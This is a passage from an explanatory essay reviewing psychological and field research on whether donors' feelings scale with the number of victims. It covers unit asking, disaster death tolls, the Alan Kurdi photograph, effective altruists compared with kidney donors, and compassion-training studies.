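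But comparing options doesn't ensure that people use the numbers. In the Vienna experiment, most people saw both options and still chose to feed a larger share of the hungry rather than a larger number of people. *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2023) describes other experiments in which more people supported a project for four children than one for six adults. People may have good reasons for preferring children, but donors comparing two projects can evidently give more weight to age or proportion than to the number of lives.

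None of these choices shows that comparison changes feeling. Someone can pick seven children over one because seven is more, without feeling more for the seven. The best hint of an effect on feeling comes from the British brain-scanning study, whose participants felt worse about headlines with more lives at stake. Seeing many different numbers in one sitting may have helped their feelings track the numbers. But no separate group rated only one headline each, so nobody knows how much the comparison contributed.

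Seeing one victim and then several doesn't always make people respond to the number. The Swedish students who saw one, two and eight children in turn gave slightly less as the number rose. They were judging separate appeals and may not have thought their answers should be consistent.

### Asking first about one person

Unit asking is a fundraising method that makes this comparison within a single appeal. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) first asked potential donors how much they would hypothetically give to help one needy person, then how much they would give to help the whole group of 20. The method is meant to work because people who have named an amount for one person realise they should offer more for 20.

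In the original scenario, a kindergarten principal wanted to buy Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* (Simmons, 2013) reports that people asked about one child offered about $15, while a separate group asked about all 20 offered roughly the same amount, about $18. Offers for all 20 were 0.88 standard deviations higher when people were asked about one child first. Hsee and colleagues also found that this approach increased donations in real fundraisers.

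Simmons repeated the scenario twice and found smaller increases, of 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations. Only the second, with about 150 people in each group, was statistically significant. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020) then tested the method in a large experiment on appeals for children, animals and the environment, and offers increased for all three.

Larger gifts don't show that donors have become sensitive to the number of people, which researchers can test only by varying the size of the group. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023), by Maier and colleagues, did this in four studies with 2,045 people and found no evidence that people offered more for larger groups. Asking first about one person raised offers, but the increase did not depend on the size of the group. Asking about a series of growing groups raised offers further in three of the four studies, but they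 still did not depend on the size of the final group.

So unit asking is useful to a charity that has already chosen whom to help, but it doesn't help a donor compare charities. Someone who offers $15 for one child would have to offer $300 for 20 to value them all equally. A boost that is the same for groups of different sizes can't make donations rise in proportion to the number of children, and a charity helping five children could use unit asking as easily as one helping 500.

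The method can also backfire. Across three studies, Moche and colleagues asked 3,442 Americans to imagine working for an aid organisation and to judge projects that would deliver medicine to sick villagers by drone. In the first two studies, some participants rated a project for one person, or a few people, before rating one for a larger group. This often led them to rate the larger project as less worth supporting than people who rated it alone did. When both projects helped only children, for example, the rating for 20 children fell from 82 to 76 out of 100. Participants may have been anchoring on the lower rating they had just given.

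In the third study, some participants considered one of the 20 children in a project before rating the whole project. They gave it 87, compared with 82 from people who rated it without that step, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. People who had first rated a separate project for one child gave the 20-child project 80. Considering one person first apparently raises the rating only when that person belongs to the group the donor will then help.

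None of these experiments shows that unit asking changes what donors feel. Moche and colleagues measured how important, urgent and worthy of funding the projects seemed, and the other experiments measured offers or gifts. Hsee and colleagues attribute the increase to a wish for consistency, which a donor can satisfy by multiplying, without feeling more for the other 19 children.

Ratings of the drone projects rose with the number of people even without unit asking. In the third study, people who saw only one project at first gave an average rating of 64 to a project for one child and 82 to a project for 20. Sending a drone for a single patient may have looked wasteful, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect stronger feeling. In a fifth study, Maier and his colleagues asked 537 people what a programme was worth to them, rather than what they would donate, and again found that numbers affected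 the answers. People may use numbers more readily to judge a programme than to decide on a gift, although the survey about oiled birds shows that they can ignore them in both cases.

### Drawing every victim

A chart can show each victim as a small human figure, so a reader sees 20 people as well as the number 20. This might help by giving the reader something to picture and by making numbers easier to compare, since 200 figures visibly fill more space than ten.

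The drone projects were shown with pictures of this kind, with one silhouette for each person a project would help, and the projects' ratings rose with the number of people. But every version had silhouettes, so the researchers can't tell whether people would have responded to the numbers just as well without the pictures.

Repeating a photograph doesn't guarantee a larger response. When Hsee and Rottenstreich showed people either one picture of an endangered panda or four copies of the same picture, donations did not differ significantly. The repetition may have made it hard to see the pandas as four separate animals. Silhouettes have the same weakness because they are nearly identical. Distinct portraits would avoid this problem, but Kogut and Ritov's photographs of eight different children didn't attract more donations than a photograph of one. Nobody could look through hundreds of thousands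 of portraits either.

There is no good evidence that drawing every victim strengthens feeling or increases gifts. Such a drawing may still help readers understand a quantity. A chart of the 498 Nigerian children in GiveWell's example, with one figure in a different colour, would show at a glance that protecting 498 children saves about one life.

### Believing that help matters

*Unlocking compassion in the face of mass suffering* (Callahan, 2019) describes a study in which the psychologists Daniel Lim and David DeSteno asked 82 people to read about Darfur, look at a photograph of one child or eight, and rate their compassion. The participants then reported how much illness, violence, bereavement and other hardship they had been through. Those who had been through more hardship felt more compassion for eight children than for one, but those who had been through little did not.

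In a second experiment, people who had faced more hardship were also more likely to believe they could help. Lim and DeSteno think that people who have received help in a crisis know how much a small act can matter. Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society, mentions their example of the "Cajun Navy", boat owners who survived Hurricane Katrina and now help people caught in other floods.

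To test whether the belief mattered, the researchers told half the participants in another experiment that they had a personality trait that made them good at helping. These participants felt more compassion for the eight children, regardless of how much hardship they had experienced themselves. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *How Life Adversity Can Make Us Resistant to Psychic Numbing* (2019), people with little experience of hardship who were told this felt as much compassion as people with more experience who weren't.

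This is the clearest case of a method that raised feeling for a group. But the outcome was compassion rather than giving, and only one experiment provides evidence that a change in belief causes the increase. Cameron and Payne's measure of whether help would do any good didn't explain their results, and the Oregon study found only a weak link between perceived usefulness and giving. People in the 2022 retest felt more for eight children than for one, even though they received no message about their abilities. Belief in one's own power also might not fully explain the effect of hardship. *Guilt underlies compassion among those who have suffered adversity* (2023) proposes that people who have been through hardship may also feel more guilt when they see others suffer.

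If the result holds up, cost-per-life estimates might help donors feel effective. Lim and DeSteno had to invent a personality trait to make people feel that way, but a donor who learns that $4,000 can prevent a death has a real reason to. Someone with only $50 to give might conclude that they can't save anyone. A charity could truthfully tell them that $50 protects about seven children from malaria for a season, as long as it doesn't imply that all seven would otherwise have died.

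### Imagining how a victim feels

The most direct approach is to ask people to feel more. In many experiments on empathy, researchers tell participants to imagine the thoughts and feelings of someone in distress. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues, 2020) combined 177 comparisons from 85 papers on these instructions. The outcome was empathic concern, which nearly all the studies measured by asking how sympathetic, tender or compassionate people felt. The exception was Cameron and Payne's third experiment, in which people used a slider to rate how upset they were.

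| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Difference in concern (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine the victim's feelings, against no instruction | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| No instruction, against remain objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagine the victim's feelings, against remain objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |

The most common design compares people who imagine a victim's feelings with people who try to stay objective. Most of the large difference between them arises because the objective group feels less concern than people who receive no instruction, not because imagining increases concern. The 0.68 is also probably too high, because the literature contains more significant results than studies of that size should produce. The other two estimates changed much less when McAuliffe and colleagues corrected for publication bias in several ways.

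Most people already feel concern when they learn about someone in distress, so instructing them to feel it adds little. In one large experiment, people with no instruction rated their empathy at 5.67 out of 7, and people who tried to stay objective still reported 5.07. McAuliffe and colleagues thought the instruction might help more when people read about a victim instead of hearing or seeing them, since a written account leaves out the face and voice, but they found no reliable sign that it did.

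The meta-analysis didn't examine whether the number of victims matters. Many of the experiments described a particular person in detail, whereas a cost-per-life estimate describes no one in particular. Imagining such a person might therefore do more for someone reading an estimate than it did in the experiments, but this is a guess. The studies also can't show what months of practice would do. McAuliffe and colleagues mention compassion training, which has increased helping in some experiments, as a reason to think people can exceed their usual level of concern.

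The effect of trying to be objective is more worrying for effective altruists. An analyst who tries to read about malaria deaths objectively all day may feel less for each child than someone who reads without trying to be objective. But participants in these experiments were told to avoid imagining what the victim had been through, and estimating a cost per life doesn't require that. An analyst can check the death rate in a spreadsheet and also think about what it is like for a child to have malaria.

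### Matching, ranking and one-life feeling

Nobody has shown that any of these methods makes feeling grow in proportion to the number of victims. For that to happen, eight children would have to produce eight times as much feeling as one. The increase in the 2022 retest was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Rating scales could not measure an eightfold increase, however, for anyone who gave a single child more than the lowest scores.

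There is better evidence that people can feel more for a larger group when the numbers are small. Lim and DeSteno raised compassion for eight children above compassion for one, and participants in the retest ranked the two correctly without help. Both studies used photographs of a few children. The only evidence here for larger numbers comes from 25 people who rated headlines, and they reported feeling worse about larger death tolls without any special method. No one has tested whether people can learn to feel a difference between 400,000 and 500,000 malaria deaths.

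Feeling for one person needs the least intervention, because most people already have it when they learn about a particular person. A name and a photograph can make that person easier to picture, and telling people about 20,000 other children did not noticeably reduce their sympathy for Rokia. The meta-analysis suggests that people lose this feeling more easily than they increase it. For a giver who wants to keep it while working with numbers, the evidence is stronger for avoiding deliberate detachment than for trying to imagine harder.

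## What donors do outside the laboratory

In most of the experiments so far, people decided what to do with hypothetical money or a few dollars that a researcher had just given them. Field studies follow people who give their own money, usually without knowing that anyone is studying them. But nobody asks these donors what they feel. Researchers see only an appeal or a news event and the gifts that follow, so they have to infer whether feeling influenced the giving.

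### Letters to past donors

Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, ran the field test closest to the Rokia experiments. They mailed appeals to 25,797 of a charity's past donors, some about one identifiable victim and others about a statistical victim. The letter about the identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger gifts.

With that many letters, they would probably have noticed an advantage as large as Rokia's in the original study, where she received more than twice as much. They could have missed a small one, because most recipients of a fundraising letter give nothing and a few large gifts can change the average. Past donors may also need less persuading than strangers. Real donors do sometimes respond to identification. In the housing appeal, which was also a field study, Small and Loewenstein found that people gave more when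 the charity had already selected the family.

Lesner and Rasmussen also checked what the same people gave to the charity's other campaigns. They found some evidence that getting a letter reduced those gifts, whichever letter it was. A charity that counts only the replies to a moving appeal may therefore overestimate how much extra money it raised.

In *The Effect of Effectiveness*, Karlan and Wood (2017) tested whether evidence puts donors off. The charity Freedom from Hunger mailed its past donors a story about one person it had helped, and some of the letters also described scientific research on the programme's impact. On average, mentioning the research made no difference to how many people gave or how much. But it made donors who had previously given large amounts more likely to give, and they gave more, while it made those who had given small amounts less likely to give.

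Karlan and Wood suggest that some donors give for the pleasant feeling of having helped, which analysis spoils, while others give for the results. According to J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, infrequent donors did not change their giving significantly, perhaps because fewer of them read the letter. The division between large and small donors is plausible but, like any difference between subgroups, less certain than the average result. Large donors may also be richer or better educated.

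The result still matters for effective altruists, who probably resemble the large donors. If analysis weakened everyone's response to a person in need, as the arithmetic experiment suggested, the large donors should have given less too. But the letter said only that a programme worked, not how many people it helped, so the trial can't show whether they would respond to that number.

### Group photographs on GoFundMe

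On the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, people post a photograph and a story and ask for money, often for a relative or friend. Visitors who browse the site see many appeals in a grid, a case of joint evaluation. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, tested whether compassion fade occurs when donors can compare appeals in this way. He downloaded appeals from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and used software to count the people in each profile photograph. After he removed the most successful appeals as outliers, 64,024 remained. On average, they had raised $4,390 and showed 2.6 people.

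Meier compared appeals in the same category, such as medical bills or sports, that also had similar descriptions. Among appeals that showed 12 people or fewer, one more person increased donations by about $25 in most estimates. When he included larger groups, many of the estimates were not significantly different from zero. None of the 256 models in his main analysis showed a significant fall in donations as the number of people rose.

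Meier then fitted curved models, and in most of them each additional person added less to donations than the one before. Vuković (2025), in *The Compassion Fade Effect*, a summary of Meier's published article, reports that donations peaked at six people and then declined, in an analysis of nearly 30,000 appeals. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the model. In one set of curved models, the initial gain per person was around $500 in the United States and $100 in Canada and Australia, and it disappeared in Britain.

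A gain of $25 is about 0.6% of what the average appeal raised. If donors valued each person equally, an appeal for two people would raise twice as much as an appeal for one. So the study is good evidence against compassion fade in this setting, but donors still seem to give almost no weight to the number of people.

The number of people in a photograph is also a poor measure of how many need help. A picture of a sick girl with her parents and two brothers shows five people, only one of whom is a patient. Her family may also have more friends and relatives to send the link to than someone pictured alone. Many GoFundMe donors give because a friend asked them, without looking at any other appeal. Meier tried to allow for this by adjusting for shares on social media, comments and likes, but he couldn't observe which donors had compared appeals.

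### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On September 2, 2015, photographs showed a young Syrian boy, Alan Kurdi, lying dead on a Turkish beach. More than 20 million people saw the image on social media, and newspapers around the world printed it on their front pages the next day. By then the war in Syria had lasted more than four years and, by a conservative estimate, had killed 250,000 people. Monitoring groups had published the rising death toll throughout the war.

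Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" rose sharply after the photograph appeared. They fell over the following weeks but stayed above their August level. The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees on August 4, so its records show what people gave before and after the photograph appeared.

| Period | Average given per day | Compared with the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 kronor | |
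| First week after | 1,908,437 kronor | 56 times as much |
| Second week after | 404,626 kronor | 12 times as much |
| About six weeks after | 57,990 kronor | Not significantly different |

In the first week the fund received more than it would have raised in a year at the earlier rate. The number of gifts grew faster than the amount, to more than 100 times its previous level, so the average gift became smaller. The photograph seems to have increased donations mainly by bringing in people who had not been giving to the fund.

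The surge was over by the middle of October, although more than 36,000 people were seeking asylum in Sweden each month. Monthly giving lasted longer. The number of people who signed up to give every month rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and nearly all of them were still giving in January 2016. The reported share who had cancelled by then is 0.02%, which would be less than one person and may be a slip for 2%.

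The photograph of one child and the toll of 250,000 deaths differed in more than the number of victims, so the greater response to the photograph can't be attributed to that number alone. The toll rose gradually and didn't become news on any particular day, while the photograph reached everyone at once. The photograph also appeared when refugees were already arriving in Europe in large numbers, and the Red Cross fund gave Swedes a way to help people who had reached their own country. It is also famous because of the response it produced, and later pictures of refugee children in danger had far less effect, so a typical photograph of a single victim may do very little.

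Attention might explain much of the surge without any change in how strongly people felt about refugees. In *Giving from Cues*, Henkel, Oslislo and Schwerter (2026) show that giving can depend on what a donor is thinking about. In an online experiment, people divided £10 between the British Red Cross and the International Red Cross. The researchers first told them that they would later complete a short survey on either homelessness or victims of war. Those expecting the survey on war gave the international charity 12% more, although they had learned nothing new about either charity.

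Henkel and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 105,000 donors to an international charity in Germany. Some received a letter that appealed to them as part of their neighbourhood. They were 33% less likely to sign an additional pledge, plausibly because thinking about their neighbourhood brought local needs to mind. The researchers estimate that sending this letter to everyone would have cost the charity about €30,000 a year in pledges. The letter had no effect on later rounds of fundraising, which suggests it changed donors' attention only briefly.

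### Death tolls and disaster appeals

Donors do not ignore death tolls completely. In *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid*, Ioannis Evangelidis and Bram Van den Bergh found that deadlier disasters attract more money. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Disaster Relief Donations Track Number of People Killed, Not Survivors*, private donors gave about $9,300 for each person killed, while the number of survivors affected made no apparent difference.

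In *The donation response to natural disasters*, Smith, Ottoni-Wilhelm and Scharf reanalysed the data and found that the figure of $9,300 per death depends on a few extreme cases. It falls to about $3,900 without the Asian tsunami of 2004, and to $1,100 without the Haitian earthquake of 2010 as well. The figure is therefore weak evidence that every death raises the same amount, as it would if donors multiplied a fixed sum by the number of deaths.

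Smith and colleagues got more stable results by relating percentage changes in donations to percentage changes in deaths, which amounts to fitting the same power function that Slovic applied to lives. Across 124 disasters that received donations, the exponent was 0.47, so disasters with twice as many deaths tended to receive about 39% more money. The exponent fell to 0.34 when they removed the four disasters that most affected the result. The exponent was 0.30 for 33 appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), which raises money jointly for 13 British charities.

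These exponents are far higher than the 0.02 for oiled birds, and there is no sign of a collapse. Among the eight deadliest disasters, donations rose faster than deaths, with an exponent of about 1.5. But eight cases is a very small sample, and the largest, the tsunami, had unusual publicity. It struck on December 26, when many people were at home watching television and there was little other news.

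The totals that Smith and colleagues list for individual DEC appeals vary widely. The last column divides the amount raised by the number of people affected.

| Disaster | Deaths | People affected | Raised | Per person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian tsunami, 2004 | 250,000 | 5.0 million | £392 million | £78 |
| Myanmar storm, 2008 | 138,366 | 2.4 million | £19.5 million | £8 |
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | 222,570 | 3.7 million | £107 million | £29 |
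| Pakistan floods, 2010 | 2,113 | 20.4 million | £71 million | £3 |
| Philippines storm, 2013 | 7,354 | 16.1 million | £97 million | £6 |
| Nepal earthquake, 2015 | 8,969 | 5.6 million | £87 million | £15 |

The storm in Myanmar killed 15 times as many people as the earthquake in Nepal, but the appeal for its victims raised less than a quarter as much. Donors may have had a practical reason to give less, since Myanmar's military government was obstructing foreign aid.

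These totals also can't show how any one person responds to a death toll. Deadlier disasters get more coverage, so the total can rise because more people hear about them, even if each donor gives the same amount as before. Research on American government aid suggests that coverage matters a great deal. In the economist David Strömberg's analysis of 4,755 disasters, reproduced by Smith and colleagues, deaths no longer had a significant effect on whether the government sent aid once he accounted for news coverage. Using the American aid cuts of 2025 to test how donors respond to more expected deaths would have the same problem, because urgent appeals and news stories increased at about the same time.

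Being asked seems to matter as well. Smith and colleagues followed more than 100,000 British donors through six DEC appeals. In the week after an appeal, daily donations to the DEC and its member charities were seven or eight times their usual level, and they returned to normal within two to three months. The appeals came three to six days after the disasters. People could already see the destruction and the death toll on the news in those days, but whatever they felt, they did not give significantly more until the appeal asked them to and made it easy.

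### Does emotional giving displace other giving?

A surge of donations does less good if people then give less to other causes. Smith and colleagues found no later fall in donations to the DEC and its members. Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied a much broader range of giving, using American tax records and the 327 fatal tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. Households in the same state but more than 20 miles from a tornado's path gave about $2 million more for each death. Charities in those areas did not lose donations, so the extra giving probably did not replace other donations.

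Deryugina and Marx's study uses deaths as a proxy for overall damage. Each additional death was associated with about eight more injuries and $18.5 million more in property damage, so donors may have been responding to pictures of flattened houses. The study also measured deaths on a roughly logarithmic scale, so the average of $2 million per death doesn't show that a tenth death raises as much in donations as the first. The tax records cover only people who itemise their deductions, about 30% of households, though these households make most of the donations.

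The evidence from mailed appeals is less encouraging, since Lesner and Rasmussen found that letters reduced donations to the same charity's other campaigns. People may increase their total giving after a nearby tornado but not after another letter from a familiar charity.

### What donors believe about effectiveness

Donors may give to a charity that helps few people because they don't know that another would help many more, rather than because they are numb to the others their money could have helped. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities’ effectiveness*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare the most effective charities helping the global poor with the average one. Members of the public thought the best were 1.5 times as effective. Experts said 100 times, and effective altruists said 50.

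Donors who accept the public's figure have little reason to compare charities. Giving to an average charity would achieve two thirds as much as giving to one of the best, and they could reasonably accept that loss to support a cause they care about. If the experts' figure is right, the same choice gives up 99% of the good the money could do. After Caviola and colleagues told people about the large difference, those people gave more to the most effective charity and less to the average one. They would not have changed their gifts if they were unable to respond to numbers.

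The Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on wellbeing, found an even larger gap. In *The best charities to donate to* (2025), it estimates that its top five charities do, on average, about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as a typical charity in a rich country. It says people underestimate this difference more than 300-fold, which implies a public estimate of only about three times. Caviola and colleagues made a different comparison, among charities that all help poor people abroad. Both the experts' figure and the institute's are rough estimates, so the exact size of the public's error is uncertain. But even if the true difference were ten times, most people's estimates would be far too low.

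Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, found that people give ineffectively partly because they have mistaken beliefs about disaster relief, overhead costs and how local charities compare with foreign ones, and partly because some are not motivated to give effectively. Facts can correct the mistaken beliefs without making anyone feel more, but they won't necessarily change the mind of someone who knows that a distant charity would save more lives and still prefers to help at home.

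### Whether feeling improves giving

The response to the photograph of Alan Kurdi is the best field evidence that feeling can raise the amount people give, although attention may account for much of the increase. The increase was short-lived except among those who signed up for monthly gifts. Emotional language in appeals also seems to increase giving. *Moral Framing and Online Fundraising Outcomes* (Kim and Hemphill, 2026) found that emergency and memorial appeals on GoFundMe received more gifts when they emphasised harm, but that the gifts were no larger on average. An earlier version, *The Effects of Moral Framing on Online Fundraising Outcomes* (2025), gives the sample as 14,088 campaigns. People with more serious needs may write more about harm, so the wording may not have caused the difference.

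There is no comparable evidence that feeling directs money to better uses, and in several cases it has directed money to worse ones. The American Marketing Association's *The Cost of a Smile* (2025) describes a study of more than 4,100 crowdfunding campaigns. Emotional faces in the photographs were associated with larger donations for White beneficiaries but often with smaller ones for Black beneficiaries. The researchers think donors assume that Black people are naturally more expressive, and so take their distress less seriously.

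Death tolls can mislead donors too, because aid goes to survivors. In the laboratory, Evangelidis and Van den Bergh found that people gave more to disasters with many deaths even when few survivors needed help. The pattern reversed when participants compared an earthquake that had killed 4,500 people and affected 7,500 with one that had killed 7,500 and affected 4,500. Calling the survivors "homeless" instead of "affected" also helped. In both cases people made better use of the numbers without anyone trying to make them feel more. Smith and colleagues add that part of the bias in real donations may come from poor data, since estimates of how many people a disaster has affected are much less reliable than death tolls.

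The tornado donations show that emotion can increase giving but also direct it to where it saves fewer lives. People would probably otherwise have kept the $2 million they donated per death, but at $4,000 per life it could have prevented about 500 deaths from malaria. An emotional response to a disaster is an improvement for someone who would otherwise give nothing. It helps less if someone has already set aside a tenth of their income, because the amount is fixed and a moving appeal can only change where the money goes.

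## What feeling more does to committed givers

Most people in those field studies gave a modest sum after an appeal or a disaster. Some people give far more, by pledging a tenth of their income to charity or donating a kidney to a stranger. In "On Caring", Soares claims that prominent altruists differ from other people in trusting their feelings less, not in feeling more.

### Effective altruists and kidney donors

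*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 self-described effective altruists, 65 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, and 176 ordinary adults as controls. The effective altruists said they gave an average of 15.6% of their income to charity, compared with 10.5% for the kidney donors and 3.7% for the controls.

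The table shows how many standard deviations each group's average was from the controls'. A plus sign means the group scored higher.

| Measure | Effective altruists | Kidney donors |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern (sympathy for people who suffer) | No clear difference | +0.45 |
| Personal distress (discomfort at others' suffering) | No clear difference | −0.68 |
| Naming the emotion in a written statement | −0.69 | No clear difference |
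| Enjoyment of hard thinking | +0.54 | No clear difference |
| Resisting the tempting wrong answer to a puzzle | +0.52 | −0.40 |
| Choosing money for others over money for oneself | +0.66 | +1.24 |
| Willingness to help distant strangers | +0.94 | +0.51 |
| Belief in choosing the most effective option | +1.06 | −0.43 |
| Real donations to lifesaving causes | +0.73 | +0.48 |

The effective altruists fit the first half of Soares's claim. They gave away a share of their income four times as large as the controls did, but reported about the same empathic concern (0.08 standard deviations lower) and the same distress. The groups are too small to rule out a slight difference in either direction, but Law and colleagues would probably have detected a difference as large as the kidney donors'.

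Kidney donors don't fit the claim, because they reported more concern for people who suffer and much less distress. In brain studies that Law and colleagues cite, donors also responded more strongly to the sight of someone suffering. But PsyPost's *New psychology research provides insight into the nature of extraordinary altruism* describes an earlier study in which 56 kidney donors showed no more empathy than 75 controls. With groups of that size, researchers have only about a 70% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, so the two results may not conflict, but they leave some doubt about how much more donors feel.

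The measure of empathic concern is a questionnaire with statements such as "I am often quite touched by things that I see happen." It measures a general tendency, and people may judge themselves by different standards. Participants did not report how they felt about 100 deaths or 100,000, so effective altruists could have ordinary sympathy for one person and still respond unusually to large numbers.

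The effective altruists' poor score at naming emotions doesn't show that they feel less either, because recognising an emotion is different from having one. Reading in a second language may also have lowered their score. It was probably more common among them than among the controls, since about 57% of them lived in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia or New Zealand, compared with 77% of the controls.

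The sample of effective altruists is the weakest part of the study. Law and colleagues recruited them through online channels, including Peter Singer's Twitter account, and paid them $15. They discarded 87 of 206 responses because people had failed attention checks or shared an IP address, but only one of the 66 responses from kidney donors. Some careless or false answers may well have survived among the effective altruists, and these would tend to hide real differences between this group and the controls.

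PsyPost's *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity are more morally expansive and open-minded* covers a separate study, in which people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also enjoyed hard thinking more than other people did. Law and colleagues describe the same study as evidence that these givers also have richer emotional capacities, which fits Soares's view less well. The researchers did not measure income, so some of the differences could be due to wealth.

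### How kidney donors treat strangers

Most people will give up less money for people they are less close to, a pattern called social discounting. Marsh and a colleague measured it in 21 kidney donors and 39 controls (Georgetown University, 2017). The controls became much less generous as the other person became more distant, while the donors hardly changed. In a commentary, Kalenscher (2017) writes that donors valued a complete stranger's financial welfare as much as controls valued that of a good acquaintance. Donors did not see strangers as any closer than controls did, so they apparently cared about people they still regarded as strangers.

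In *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, Rhoads sets out two possible explanations for why people donate kidneys to strangers. Donors may make an effort to overcome selfishness, or they may value strangers' welfare more to begin with. The first would be closer to Soares's picture of people who correct for feelings they don't trust. But Law and colleagues found that donors did worse than controls on arithmetic puzzles in which people must override their first answer, which gives no sign that donors are unusually prone to correcting themselves. These puzzles are a remote test of how someone decides to give away a kidney, though.

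Caring this much about strangers doesn't seem to damage donors' other relationships. In *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, Amormino, Kagel and colleagues studied 59 kidney donors and their closest friends or relatives, who were similarly altruistic.

### Do effective altruists trust their feelings less?

Two scales come closest to measuring the second half of Soares's claim. *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (Schubert and Caviola, 2024) divides the outlook of effective altruists into two traits. Expansive altruism is a willingness to help others whether near or far away, and effectiveness-focus is a willingness to choose whichever way of helping does the most good. One item on the effectiveness-focus scale asks whether people should follow evidence and reason even when they emotionally prefer another option.

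Effective altruists scored a standard deviation above the controls on effectiveness-focus, while kidney donors scored below the controls. So Soares's claim fairly describes effective altruists, though only one of the six items concerns feelings directly. It doesn't describe kidney donors, who seem to feel more than most people and have no special attachment to calculation. None of these studies specifically recruited prominent people, and the movement's leaders could differ from the members who answer surveys.

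In a study of 259 Americans by the scales' developers, people with more empathic concern scored higher on expansive altruism (a correlation of 0.48), but empathic concern was unrelated to effectiveness-focus (0.00). People who scored higher on effectiveness-focus were more inclined to help statistical victims instead of a single identifiable one (0.29), while expansive altruism was unrelated to that choice. In the general public, then, people who feel more for others are more willing to help strangers but no more focused on helping effectively.

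### Feeling and giving among effective altruists

Effective altruists feel about as much as other people on average, but those who feel more might still give differently. Law and colleagues gave participants 16 choices about where to send real money, each between a lifesaving cause, such as Malaria Consortium, and one that improves lives, such as the National Caregiving Foundation. Effective altruists who scored higher on empathy chose lifesaving causes more often, even after the researchers allowed for differences in reasoning. This association was nearly as strong as the one for reasoning (standardised coefficients of 0.32 and 0.41).

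Law and colleagues conclude that empathy and reasoning work together, which would suggest that givers don't have to feel less to choose well. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because their empathy score averages four measures and only one covers concern for people who suffer. The others assess how well people understand their own emotions and whether they have callous or impulsive traits, so a high score may mean that someone is emotionally healthy rather than deeply moved.

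Careless answers could also have produced some of the association. Someone who clicks at random will get middling scores on empathy and reasoning and choose the lifesaving cause about half the time. If a few such people remained among attentive effective altruists, all three measures would appear to rise together. That might be why the associations were strongest in the group from which attention checks had removed the most responses, though this is a guess.

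Empathy had no clear relationship with the share of income that effective altruists gave. Those who scored higher on reasoning gave a smaller share and volunteered less. Law and colleagues suggest this may be because they thought more about other uses for the money. An exploratory analysis found that empathy was associated with larger donations mainly among people who also scored high on reasoning. It was one of 21 such analyses, so other researchers would need to confirm the result before anyone relied on it.

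*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* examines the same participants' moral beliefs. When real money was at stake, effective altruists who extended moral concern to more kinds of beings gave more to lifesaving causes, but those who agreed more strongly with impartiality as a principle did not. Endorsing a principle may therefore be less closely tied to action than caring about those it covers. However, the moral concern scale measures whom people think they should care about, which need not involve much emotion.

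### Training people to share suffering

Comparisons between people can't show what happens when someone's feelings change. Researchers did try to change feelings in the experiments where they told people to imagine a victim's feelings, but those experiments lasted minutes and raised concern very little. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and their colleagues trained people for a week or more.

In *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues taught 28 women loving-kindness meditation and another 30 a technique for memorising lists. The meditation group trained for a six-hour day, then took evening classes and practised at home. They pictured someone they loved, concentrated on the warmth they felt, and gradually extended it to themselves, to people they felt neutral about and to strangers.

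Before and after the training, the women lay in a brain scanner and watched 24 silent clips, half showing people in distress. They rated their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings from 0 to 10. After the compassion training, they felt more positive, even while watching people suffer. Their negative feelings didn't fall, although the researchers had expected them to. A participant who saw a woman crying after an earthquake still felt bad, but tended to feel some warmth as well.

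In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014), Klimecki, Leiberg, Ricard and Singer tested empathy training. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that 25 women received the emotional training and 28 practised memory. For about a week, the first group tried to feel other people's suffering as if it were their own, using sentences such as "I share your pain." Their empathy and negative feelings both increased.

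Klimecki and Singer (2017) report in *The Compassionate Brain* that the women felt worse when they watched people doing everyday things, as well as when they watched scenes of suffering. After the same women spent a week on compassion training, their negative feelings returned to the original level and their positive feelings rose.

By the end, the women were closer to the kidney donors' pattern of strong concern with little distress. The results also give some support to the distinction between empathic distress and compassion. Trying to take on the pain of every child with malaria would resemble the first week's exercise, with far more suffering to absorb.

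But the experiment can't show that compassion training cured the distress. Every woman in the emotional group learned empathy first and compassion second, and none stopped after the first week or practised empathy for a second week. Their negative feelings might have faded once they stopped rehearsing other people's pain. The researchers also didn't assign participants to groups at random, and the amount of practice was unrelated to the results. In the earlier study, they encouraged the women to use their new skills while watching the clips, so some may have reported the feelings they knew the training was meant to produce.

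A later randomised trial of app-based training, *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, found more modest effects. Compassion for others rose by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, with increases after mindfulness practice as well as after exercises that dealt directly with social emotions. If general practice in paying attention works about as well, some of the improvement among the women in the Klimecki studies may have come from meditation in general.

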